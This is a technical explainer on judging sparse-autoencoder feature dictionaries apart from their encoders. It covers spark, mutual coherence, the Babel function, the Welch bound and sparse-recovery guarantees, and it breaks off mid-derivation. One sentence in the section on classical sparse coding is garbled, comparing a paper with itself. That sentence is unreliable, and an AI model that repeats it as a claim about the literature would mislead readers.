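# Judging the quality of a feature dictionary apart from the encoder that reads it

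## Feature dictionaries and the encoders that read them

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in the internal space of a neural network. Each direction should correspond to one thing the network represents, such as a passage being in French or a photograph containing a dog. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, learn these dictionaries from data, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE consists of a dictionary, which holds the directions, and an encoder, which determines which of them are present in a given input. Researchers train the two together and mostly score them together, so a bad score doesn't show which is at fault. A smaller set of measures applies to the dictionary alone. Most of these come from compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that deals with recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has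 entries, when nearly all the entries are zero.

### Activations, features and superposition

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). A vision model does the same for each small patch of an image. This vector is called the activation, x, and its length is d. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, d is 2,304.

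Most work on dictionaries assumes that a network represents each feature, meaning each property it tracks, as a fixed direction. An activation is then the sum of the directions for the features present in the input, each scaled by the feature's strength. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) state it as three conditions: there are far more directions than dimensions, any two directions overlap at most slightly, and only a few directions contribute to any one activation.

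Superposition means having more features than dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading taken along one picks up a bit of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each on or off, share a single number equal to the first minus the second. The reading for the first feature is the positive part of that number, and the reading for the second is the positive part of its negative. Both readings are right unless the two features are on at once and cancel. If each is on independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², and the readings explain a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is one in a hundred. A purely linear reading,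 without the clipping at zero, explains at most half the variance, however rare the features are.

The next example puts three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one is on with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three are on equally, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for an empty input and no method of reading it can distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore works to the extent that few features are on together, and a method for undoing it has to rely on the same fact.

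*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a million features with a hundred active at a time, methods that exploit sparsity need about 920 dimensions and a single linear map needs about 20,000. A typical transformer layer falls between the two, with 4,096. The estimates come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to one, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

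### The sparse autoencoder

Write the n feature directions as the unit-length columns of a matrix D with d rows. D is the dictionary and each column is an atom. A code z is a vector of n coefficients giving how much of each atom is present. It is k-sparse if at most k coefficients are non-zero, and its support is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients. An SAE computes

$$z = \sigma(W(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

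The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation, takes n weighted sums of the result (one per row of W), and applies σ, a simple rule that sets most of the sums to zero. ReLU, the oldest choice, zeroes the negative sums, while TopK keeps only the k largest. The dictionary then turns the code z into a reconstruction x̂. Some versions use different offsets for encoding and reconstruction. Training adjusts all the parameters to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while a penalty or a hard cap keeps z sparse. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses 4,096 atoms for activations of length 768, with forty active at a time. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 524,288 atoms on Gemma-2-2B.

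The dictionary half of this is older than the encoder half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has the same sum of atoms as the template of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)

's account of classical sparse coding, the older method for images and audio signals. Classical sparse coding has no encoder. For each activation it solves a fresh optimisation problem that involves the dictionary alone:

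$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and λ sets the price of using them. An algorithm that does this is a sparse solver. FISTA takes repeated gradient steps and shrinks small coefficients to zero; orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom that best fits what is still unexplained, refits, and picks again. An SAE's encoder replaces all that with one cheap pass. But D still makes sense without W, and so one can ask about its quality separately.

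### One error, three causes

For example, an SAE for two-dimensional activations might have three atoms, no offset, and at most one active atom per input. Given the activation x = (0.6, 0.8), it returns 0.8 times the atom (0, 1), so the reconstruction is (0, 0.8). The squared error is 0.36, which is 36% of the activation's squared length. Three different situations can produce this output.

Perhaps the network has a feature along (0.6, 0.8) that the dictionary lacks. The atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), and the last should point along the feature but is perpendicular to it. If only one atom can be used, a coefficient of 0.8 on (0, 1) is the best any method could do, so the error lies in the atoms.

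An encoder can also misread a good dictionary. Suppose the input is (0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary contains that atom along with (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the encoder's trained weights for the correct atom are (0.5, 0.5). The weighted sums are 0.6 for (1, 0), 0.8 for (0, 1) and 0.7 for the correct atom. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the largest, so it selects (0, 1). A sparse solver with the same dictionary would give the correct atom a coefficient of 1 and reduce the error to zero.

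Alternatively, the concept may not be a direction. The network might store the day of the week, for example, as a position on a circle, with x as one point on it. An atom at (0.6, 0.8) would remove the error for x but not for its neighbours on the circle. No finite list of atoms, used one at a time, can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, but two perpendicular atoms used together can if negative coefficients are allowed.

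All three happen outside toy examples, or at least theory gives reason to expect them. Mencattini and colleagues describe a trade-off that can produce wrong atoms. At a fixed sparsity, the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error can have atoms that mix several concepts, in which case better training on the same objective would not fix the problem.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple non-linearity cannot recover every sparse code, even when recovery is possible. The loss from using such an encoder instead of a solver is called the amortisation gap. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the problem with wet grass, which suggests rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass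 has not changed. How much less likely the sprinkler becomes depends on how wet the grass is, and a fixed weighted sum cannot express that dependence. Their proof covers ReLU encoders and several relatives, but not TopK, where whether each coefficient is kept depends on all the others. It also concerns exact probabilities, so it does not establish how large the error is in any given network.

The evidence for curved concepts is more direct. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders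 for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generalises the circle problem. If fewer atoms can be active than the feature has dimensions, the number of atoms needed grows without bound as the permitted error shrinks.

Allowing more active atoms may not help, because training can reward an SAE for tiling a curved feature with many rarely active atoms. In the toy circle of *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), an SAE could lower its loss slightly this way, possibly at the expense of learning rarer features. The reconstruction may still look fine, so although curved concepts can cause a bad score, a good score doesn't show that the dictionary has captured them well.

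### What the usual scores measure

The most common score is reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which is the distance between x̂ and x for a given average number of non-zero entries in the code. A variant runs the network with x̂ in place of x and measures how much of its ability to predict the next token remains. Both scores use the encoder's code and the dictionary's atoms, so changing either the encoder or the dictionary changes them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who gathered the usual scores into the benchmark *SAEBench*, caution that an infinitely wide SAE with one active atom per input could reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing.

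Two other popular scores, automated labelling and sparse probing, have a less straightforward relation to the dictionary. In automated labelling, a language model reads passages on which one coefficient of the code is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict which other passages will activate that coefficient. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. In sparse probing, researchers take a labelled concept such as sentiment, find the few coefficients whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and train a small classifier on those coefficients.

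Neither calculation uses the dictionary D, so replacing every atom with random numbers after training would leave both scores unchanged. The scores reflect the dictionary only indirectly, through the codes, which come from an encoder trained alongside it.

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can compare an SAE's codes with the true ones, but even this comparison does not separate the quality of the dictionary from that of the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe two SAEs with the same code correlation, which is the average correlation between learned and true coefficients after matching them. One SAE has correct atoms but an encoder that activates the wrong ones, while the other has wrong atoms and an encoder that compensates by routing information through correlated atoms.

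### Leaving the encoder out

A measure is encoder-independent if its value does not change when the encoder is replaced and the dictionary is kept fixed. In symbols, m(D, W, σ) = m(D, W′, σ′) for every W′ and σ′. The calculation may still use activations, a fixed solver or a second dictionary. The offset b counts as part of the dictionary because the reconstruction needs it however the code was produced.

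Some measures use the weights alone:

- spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent;
- mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms;
- the Babel function, the largest total overlap between one atom and any r others;
- restricted isometry, the property that D nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code.

Other measures use a standard sparse solver to encode activations with the dictionary, then score the resulting codes for error or for the concepts they pick out. In the example above, the error falls to zero when the encoder was at fault and stays at 0.36 in the other two situations. The result depends on the dictionary, the data and the solver, so a fair comparison has to keep the solver's settings fixed.

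The remaining measures compare the dictionary with another one, either the true dictionary in synthetic data or a dictionary from a second training run. The standard measure is matched cosine, which pairs the atoms one to one to maximize total similarity, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs.

A few measures that appear independent of the encoder still depend partly on it. Nelson and colleagues test an approximate form of restricted isometry, because the exact form requires checking every combination of atoms, and there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose forty from 4,096. Their formula uses only dot products between atoms, but the encoder determines which atoms they test, since for each input they take the 2k atoms with its largest raw outputs. A different encoder would select different groups, so the same dictionary could get a different score. Starting a solver from the encoder's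 code raises a similar but milder concern. If the problem has a single optimum, the starting point affects the result only when the solver stops before converging.

A test is encoder-independent in this sense if its calculation does not use the encoder, even if the encoder affected how the dictionary was learned. Vafaii and colleagues note that the encoder's errors during training shape the updates to the dictionary, and that a poor dictionary in turn limits what the encoder can learn to read. A dictionary can therefore fail an encoder-independent test because it was trained with a bad encoder.

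### Recovering the code and recovering the dictionary

All of these measures involve two questions. The first, code recovery, is whether only one k-sparse code fits an input x given a known dictionary D, and whether a computationally practical algorithm can find it. The second, dictionary recovery, is whether D itself is right. O'Neill and colleagues built their synthetic experiments around this distinction, using sixteen features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. In one set-up they supply the true codes and train only an encoder to predict them, in another they supply the true dictionary and leave only the codes to find, and in the last they supply neither.

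Dictionary recovery is the harder problem to pin down. For any invertible n-by-n matrix M,

$$x = Dz = (DM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so a different dictionary with different codes gives the same activation. Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives, since a typical M turns a code with forty non-zero entries into one with thousands. The order, sign and scale of the atoms stay arbitrary even then, and "right" can only mean right up to those. For a real network, moreover, nobody has the true dictionary to compare with. Nelson and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker, that two training runs on the same data arrive at nearly the same atoms and codes. They call this a "bare minimum", which seems fair: two runs that disagree cannot both be right, while two that agree may share a mistake.

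Whether a dictionary has the right atoms and whether it determines the codes are separate questions. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms, so even perfect knowledge of the dictionary can fail to determine the codes. Whether training produces such dictionaries is an empirical question. Unique codes also don't show that the atoms are right. The two dictionaries in the example, one containing (0.6, 0.8) and the other (0.8, −0.6) in its place, both have a mutual coherence of 0.8 and a spark of 3. Every single-atom code is unique under either, and only a comparison with the true directions shows which dictionary is wrong. The same holds for full-size dictionaries, since a large enough matrix of random numbers satisfies restricted isometry with high probability, and its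 columns need not correspond to anything in the network.

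## Spark and unique sparse explanations

A set of atoms is linearly dependent if some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, equals the zero vector. A dictionary's spark is the size of its smallest dependent set. A spark of 2 means that two atoms lie on the same line through the origin, and a spark of 3 means that no two do but some three lie in the same plane through the origin.

David Donoho and Michael Elad named the spark in 2003. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, trace it to earlier work in psychometrics, where it is called the Kruskal rank, and in the theory of error-correcting codes. A code can correct k errors if any two valid messages differ in more than 2k places, and the same 2k appears in the theorem for dictionaries.

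### The uniqueness theorem

Every k-sparse code is the only k-sparse explanation of its activation exactly when spark(D) > 2k.

To see why, suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some group of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, and the spark is at most 2k.

Conversely, if the spark is 2k or less, some non-zero vector h with at most 2k non-zero entries satisfies Dh = 0. We can split those entries into two groups of at most k, then put the first group in a code z and the second, with its signs reversed, in a code z′. Then h = z − z′, so Dz = Dz′, and two different k-sparse codes explain the same activation.

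Bruckstein and colleagues show that a code with fewer than spark(D)/2 non-zero entries is the sparsest of all the codes that reproduce its activation. Finding the sparsest code generally means searching through an enormous number of combinations, but anyone who knows the spark can confirm that a candidate below this limit is the sparsest by counting its non-zero entries.

All this assumes that the code reproduces the activation exactly, and SAE codes don't. When Nelson and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the squared error was between 0.148 and 0.179 on activations scaled to length one. The theorem then applies to the reconstruction x̂. No other k-sparse code produces exactly x̂, but other k-sparse codes may produce reconstructions that are just as close to x. In the earlier example with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), the spark is as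 high as it can be in a plane. But if only one atom can be active, (1, 0) and (0, 1) approximate the activation (1, 1) equally well.

### Two explanations of one activation

Ambiguity can also arise with no error at all. Take three atoms in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

No two are parallel and any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so the spark is 3. That is enough for codes with one active atom (3 > 2) but not for codes with two (3 < 4). Since d₂ = d₁ + d₃,

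$$d_1 + d_2 = 2d_1 + d_3 = \left(\tfrac{3}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both reconstruct this activation exactly, with two active atoms each and no negative coefficients. If the atoms stood for French, legal language and poetry, the first code would describe a French legal text and the second a poem with twice as large a French coefficient. A solver that penalises the sum of the coefficients would return the first code, whose sum is 2 rather than 3, even if the network had actually added 2d₁ and d₃.

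Some interpretability researchers argue from cases like this that standard SAEs don't give well-defined explanations. If one atom is a combination of two others, an activation can have several codes with the same sparsity and error, so a description of the active features depends on which code the encoder returns. The algebra is correct, but exact relations like d₂ = d₁ + d₃ are rare in high dimensions. For activations of length 768, a typical dictionary has no dependent group of fewer than 769 atoms, so two different codes with forty active atoms each never give exactly the same reconstruction. The argument is stronger for real SAEs if it rests on approximate relations between atoms, because several codes are then about equally good and the reconstruction error is large enough to hide the difference.

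The theorem also allows negative coefficients, which ReLU and the usual TopK encoders do not produce. In the small example, replacing d₂ with −d₂ puts the three atoms 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of superposition. The spark is still 3, but the atoms now sum to zero only when added in equal amounts. Two different non-negative codes for the same activation must therefore differ by the same amount in every entry, so the larger one has three non-zero entries. Every non-negative code with two active atoms is therefore unique. For an ordinary SAE, a spark above 2k is sufficient but not necessary for unique codes, and two dictionaries can have the same spark even if only one of them gives unique codes.

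### Why spark is a poor score

Spark resembles rank, the largest number of linearly independent atoms, but is much harder to compute. Bruckstein and colleagues note that computing it is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code, which is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. One small dependent group shows that the spark is low, but showing that it is high requires ruling out every such group. Unique codes with forty active atoms require a spark above 80, and confirming this by brute force for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms would mean checking about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80 atoms. Mutual coherence gives an easily computed lower bound on the spark.

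Spark would rarely help to choose between two dictionaries, even if it were easy to compute exactly. In d dimensions, a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has a spark of d + 1 with probability 1. This is the maximum, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent. Trained weights are not random in this sense, but an exact dependence among fewer atoms would still be a coincidence unless something forced it, such as a duplicated atom or a dictionary that spans only part of the space. Most trained dictionaries for activations of length 768 therefore probably have the same spark as a random dictionary, 769, which guarantees unique codes with up to 384 active atoms.

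Spark also does not detect near-duplicates. Consider the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle between the first and the third. The spark is 3 when θ is 45 degrees and still 3 when θ is 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree. It falls to 2 only when θ reaches zero. At 0.01 radians, the activation (1, 0.005) lies midway between the two nearly parallel atoms, and either one reproduces it with an error of about half a percent of its length, so a trace of noise would determine which one a solver picked. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, observe that finding sparse codes is in general unstable when the data are noisy. They prove that stable recovery is possible if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure, which spark does not measure.

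### The round-trip condition

In the SAE literature, spark is mostly an assumption in proofs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it to argue that TopK SAEs can learn the same dictionary in every training run. They start from a round-trip condition, which holds if the encoder E recovers every k-sparse code z from the activation Dz.

This implies a spark above 2k, because if Dz = Dz′, then z = E(Dz) = E(Dz′) = z′. In the three-atom example, an encoder given (3/2, √3/2) can return only one code, so the round trip must fail for at least one of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1).

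Song and colleagues combine this with a theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer about recovering the dictionary itself. Suppose two dictionaries with n atoms both have a spark above 2k, and both reproduce the same data exactly with k-sparse codes. If the data include a suitable set of

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples, the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order, sign and scale of their atoms. TopK enforces the sparsity, and Song and colleagues argue that training pushes the SAE towards zero error and a successful round trip.

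In practice, training does not reach zero error. The number of examples given by the formula is also unattainable, exceeding 10¹⁹⁴ for 4,096 atoms with forty active. That many examples are sufficient but not necessary. For the paper's synthetic test, with sixteen atoms and three active, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but the TopK SAEs recovered the atoms almost completely from 50,000.

The round trip is a more serious difficulty. The encoder in the proof takes the dot product of the activation with every atom and keeps the k largest in magnitude. If two atoms have a cosine similarity of c, their sum has a dot product of 1 + c with each of them, so the code (1, 1) comes back as (1 + c, 1 + c). For k of 2 or more, an exact round trip therefore requires every pair of atoms to be perpendicular, which rules out superposition. Separate encoder weights W do not solve this. To return every code,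 WD must be the n-by-n identity matrix, which has rank n, but the rank of WD is at most d.

A looser condition also ensures a spark above 2k. It is enough for the encoder to return every k-sparse code with an error below 1/√2, or about 71%, of the code's length. If the spark were 2k or less, two k-sparse codes with no active atoms in common would give the same activation, and no single output could be that close to both. The condition is hard to verify because there are far too many possible combinations of atoms to test them all. A test on codes that occur in the data can establish only that no two very different codes among them give the same activation.

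The spark condition is not always necessary for recovering atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) prove in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* that some or all of the original atoms can be recovered from noisy data even when the dictionary fails the condition or the researcher overestimates the number of atoms.

### Expander dictionaries

Exact dependence becomes a practical concern when most entries of each atom are zero. To save storage, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) gives every atom the same small number w of non-zero entries. A random mask fixes their positions before training, and training adjusts only their values. With w = 7 on the language model Qwen2.5-3B, the dictionary has 293 times fewer learned values than a full one. The SAE still recovers 84% of what an SAE with a full dictionary does, measured by how well the model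 predicts text from the reconstructions.

Such a mask could easily ruin the spark. Eight atoms with their non-zero entries in the same seven positions are dependent whatever the values are. Mendoza-Smith's theorem excludes this through two conditions. The first, expansion, is that the atoms in any group of up to 2k are spread over many positions. A group of s atoms could cover at most ws positions, and it must cover at least (1 − ε)ws for some small ε. The second is flatness, meaning that no atom puts too much of its length into a few entries. The flatness factor β is √w times the largest absolute entry in the dictionary, so it is 1 if all the non-zero entries have the same size and at most √w. If 2β²ε < 1, then every vector u with at most 2k non-zero entries satisfies

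$$\|Du\|_1 \ge \sqrt{w}\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 2\beta\varepsilon\right)\|u\|_1.$$

The factor in brackets is positive, so Du can be zero only if u is zero. The spark is therefore greater than 2k, and every k-sparse code is unique.

The inequality is more informative than the spark because it gives a margin, meaning that two very different k-sparse codes must produce correspondingly different activations. Mendoza-Smith draws the conclusion only for exact data, where the activation equals the offset plus a k-sparse sum of atoms.

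Even that conclusion does not cover all the trained SAEs. In the main experiment, activations have length 512 and 64 atoms are active. Since β is at least 1, the theorem requires ε below one half, so any 128 atoms must cover more than half of the positions they would cover without overlap. With w = 8 non-zero entries per atom, that would be more than 512 positions, so the guarantee cannot hold for w of 8 or more, however well training goes. It may hold for smaller w, but certifying the expansion of a given mask is also NP-hard. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design and does not claim that it certifies the experiments.

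### A stable dictionary with ambiguous codes

The impossibility theorem of Nelson and colleagues concerns what can happen when the spark is low. Its simplest case has two active atoms and a dictionary of four atoms in a plane:

$$e_1 = (1, 0), \qquad e_2 = (0, 1), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{5}}(2, 1), \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{5}}(1, 2).$$

Every point in the plane is a combination of e₁ and e₂, and also of p and q. For instance, (1, 1) equals both e₁ + e₂ and (√5/3)(p + q). If one encoder always used the first pair and another always used the second, their reconstructions would be identical, but they would share no active atoms.

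For larger k, the construction adds further atoms, all within the same k-dimensional subspace. The theorem then holds for any continuous encoder that activates at most k atoms. The proof rewrites the encoder's reconstruction in two ways, one with e₁ and e₂ and one with p and q. If the reconstruction has some component in the plane of these four atoms, at least one of the two codes has a different support from the original, and the alternative encoder uses that code. Nelson and colleagues checked this version in the proof assistant Lean. It shows that the encoders disagree on at least one input, while the statement in their paper's main text concerns a set of inputs with positive probability.

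Suppose that two training runs produce this same dictionary. Their matched cosine is 1, so they agree perfectly by that measure. But reconstruction error does not favor either run's encoder, so a feature may be present in one run's code and absent from the other's for the same input. A stable dictionary therefore does not guarantee stable codes, and researchers who want both have to test the codes separately.

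How often this happens in practice is a separate question. Nelson and colleagues call the underlying fact well known in sparse coding, and their dictionary is an extreme case. With forty active atoms and 768-dimensional activations, all 4,096 atoms would lie in a forty-dimensional subspace, and the SAE would lose everything outside it. The alternative encoder in the proof is also odd because it uses the same k atoms for every input. It needs negative coefficients for some reconstructions. For example, (1, 0) is a positive multiple of p minus a positive multiple of q. An encoder limited to non-negative coefficients could use the second pair only for points between p and q.

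Three atoms that share a plane are enough to make some codes ambiguous, even if the other 4,093 atoms span the whole space. If the three only nearly share a plane, the spark may be at its maximum, but those codes are still ambiguous for any encoder that tolerates a small error.

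## Coherence and its recovery guarantees

Coherence measures use the angles between atoms, so unlike the spark they rise gradually as atoms move closer together. They are also quick to compute. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms has about 134 million pairs, and a graphics card can calculate all their cosines in about a second.

### Three measures of overlap

Mutual coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. For unit-length atoms this is

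$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |\langle d_i, d_j \rangle|.$$

The coherence μ is 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular to each other and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. In the earlier example of three atoms in a plane, where d₂ = d₁ + d₃, every pair is 60 or 120 degrees apart, so μ is ½.

Mean squared coherence averages over all pairs instead of taking the worst:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \langle d_i, d_j \rangle^2.$$

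Adding one unit of an atom to an activation changes the activation's dot product with each other atom by the cosine between the two atoms. For an average atom, the total squared change across the other atoms is n − 1 times the mean squared cosine, where n is the number of atoms. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use this quantity to bound the unintended effects of editing one feature.

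The Babel function adds up the overlaps between one atom and a group of r others, and takes the worst case:

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{i} \; \max_{|S| = r,\; i \notin S} \; \sum_{j \in S} |\langle d_i, d_j \rangle|.$$

For each atom, one adds its r largest absolute cosines with other atoms, and the largest total is the Babel function. Batenkov, Romano and Elad (2017) credit it to the mathematician Joel Tropp in *On the global-local dichotomy in sparsity modeling*. It equals the coherence μ when r = 1 and never exceeds rμ.

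The three can differ sharply. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the length of Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors, moving two atoms together until their cosine is 0.9 raises mutual coherence from about 0.13 to 0.9, but raises the mean by little more than a thousandth of a percent. Giving every atom in the original dictionary a component of 0.3 along one common direction raises the mean about twentyfold, but raises mutual coherence only from 0.13 to about 0.2. Such a shared component might appear if the offset b failed to remove the average activation.

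The Babel function detects an atom that is nearly a blend of several others. Suppose ten atoms are perpendicular to each other and an eleventh is 0.3 times their sum plus a small remainder. The largest cosine between any two atoms is 0.3, so μ is 0.3, the same as if only one pair overlapped that much. Yet the ten atoms account for 90% of the eleventh's squared length, and μ₁(10) is 3.

### From small overlaps to recoverable codes

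Low coherence forces the spark to be high. Suppose s atoms are dependent, so that c₁d₁ + … + c_s d_s = 0, and number them so that c₁ is the largest coefficient in magnitude. Taking the dot product with d₁ gives

$$c_1 = -\sum_{i=2}^{s} c_i \langle d_i, d_1 \rangle.$$

Each of the s − 1 terms on the right is at most μ|c₁| in size. Therefore |c₁| ≤ (s − 1)μ|c₁|, and s is at least 1 + 1/μ. This holds for every dependent group, including the smallest, so

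$$\text{spark}(D) \ge 1 + \frac{1}{\mu}.$$

For the three atoms in a plane the bound is 3, which is the exact spark. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, reaches the same inequality through the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products. Since k-sparse codes are unique when the spark exceeds 2k, they are certainly unique when

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Under the same condition, practical algorithms find the code. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks one atom at a time, is the easier case. Let x be a sum of k atoms, and let z₁ be the coefficient largest in size, with atom d₁. The dot product of x with d₁ is at least |z₁|(1 − (k − 1)μ) in size, because each of the other atoms can cancel at most μ|z₁|. An atom outside the support has a dot product of at most kμ|z₁| in size. The first pick is therefore correct if kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which rearranges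 to the condition above. After each pick the algorithm refits the coefficients, and the remainder is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the next pick is correct by the same argument. The remainder is also perpendicular to the atoms already picked, so the algorithm never picks one twice and has the whole support after k steps.

Basis pursuit chooses, among all codes that reproduce x exactly, the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Any such code other than the true code z has the form z + h, where h is nonzero and Dh = 0. By the same dot-product argument, no entry of h can exceed, in absolute value, a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the sum of the absolute entries of h. If k satisfies the condition, the k entries on the support of z account for less than half of that sum. Moving from z to z + h therefore adds more to the sum of absolute coefficients outside the support than it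 can remove inside, so basis pursuit returns z. Theodoridis, Kopsinis and Slavakis (2012), in *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing*, credit two independent papers from 2003 with this theorem, which explained why basis pursuit had so often returned the sparsest code in practice.

Replacing (k − 1)μ and kμ in the matching pursuit argument with the actual worst-case sums gives Tropp's condition:

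$$\mu_1(k) + \mu_1(k-1) < 1.$$

The Babel condition also suffices for both algorithms, and it is less demanding because μ₁(r) is at most rμ. In a dictionary where each atom has one neighbour at a cosine of 0.3 and overlaps every other atom by 0.02, mutual coherence covers codes with up to 2 active atoms, while the Babel condition covers up to 11. The Babel condition helps little when a dictionary contains near-duplicates, however. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.5 or more, the sum is at least 1 for k = 2, so the condition covers only codes with a single active atom.

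### How low coherence can go

With more atoms than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives the minimum. Lu's proof goes through the sum of squared overlaps. The d-by-d matrix DDᵀ has d eigenvalues, which add up to n because every atom has length one. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared dot products between atoms, and d numbers with a total of n have squares adding up to at least n²/d. Subtracting n for each atom's product with itself and dividing by n(n − 1) shows that mean squared coherence is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest square is at least the average, so

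$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}.$$

Equality requires that every pair of atoms have the same absolute cosine and that the atoms be spread evenly over the whole space. The three atoms in a plane achieve it, since the formula gives ½ for n = 3 and d = 2.

For d = 2,304 and n = 16,384, the recovery theorem gives the following limits.

| Dictionary | μ | Largest k covered |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum under the Welch bound | 0.019 | 26 |
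| Random directions | about 0.13 | 4 |
| Any dictionary with a pair at cosine 0.9 | at least 0.9 | 1 |

The value for random directions comes from the approximation 2√(ln n/d). Lu's formula, √(2 ln n/d), would give 0.09 here, but that seems too low. Chen and Peng (2014), in *Improved mutual coherence of some random overcomplete dictionaries for sparse representation*, generated random dictionaries of 4,000 atoms in 2,000 dimensions and found a limit on k of about 4.65, which corresponds to a μ of 0.12. For dictionaries of that size, Lu's formula gives 0.09 and the approximation used here gives 0.13.

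SAEs mostly operate beyond these limits. Nelson and colleagues use 40 active atoms, and Mendoza-Smith tests values from 16 to 128. A guarantee at k = 40 requires μ below 1/79, or about 0.013, which is impossible for any dictionary of the size in the table. Adding atoms doesn't help, because the Welch bound then rises towards 1/√d, which is 1/48. At the dimensions Nelson and colleagues use, even an ideal dictionary would have a guarantee only up to k = 15. Miller and colleagues use 20 active atoms out of 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B, which the Welch bound permits, but their dictionary would need μ below 0.026, and random directions at that size have a μ of about 0.14.

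Theodoridis and colleagues contrast this limit of roughly √d/2 with the spark's limit of roughly d/2. Part of the gap comes from a loose proof, but for some dictionaries uniqueness does fail well below d/2. One example is a dictionary of d spikes, each with a single non-zero entry, and d Fourier waves, whose entries are complex numbers. Its coherence is 1/√d, close to the minimum. Theodoridis and colleagues give its spark as d + 1, which is right when d is prime but wrong when d is 2,304, or 48². In that dimension, a sum of 48 evenly spaced spikes exactly equals a sum of 48 waves, so two different codes with 48 active atoms each explain the same activation. The coherence theorem covers k up to 24 for this dictionary, within a factor of two of the point where uniqueness fails.

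Miller and colleagues report high overlap between features in real SAEs but give no value of μ, and Nelson and colleagues call it "poorly understood" whether SAE dictionaries meet conditions like these. Measuring μ would still help find near-duplicates, but it isn't needed to decide whether the theorem applies at k = 40, because the Welch bound already rules that out.

### Recovery with noise

The theorem so far assumes that the code reproduces the activation exactly. Lu shows that low coherence also implies restricted isometry, which gives a version for noisy data. For any vector h with at most 2k non-zero entries,

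$$\|Dh\|^2 \ge \bigl(1 - (2k-1)\mu\bigr)\|h\|^2.$$

If two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reconstruct x to within a distance ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart. It follows that

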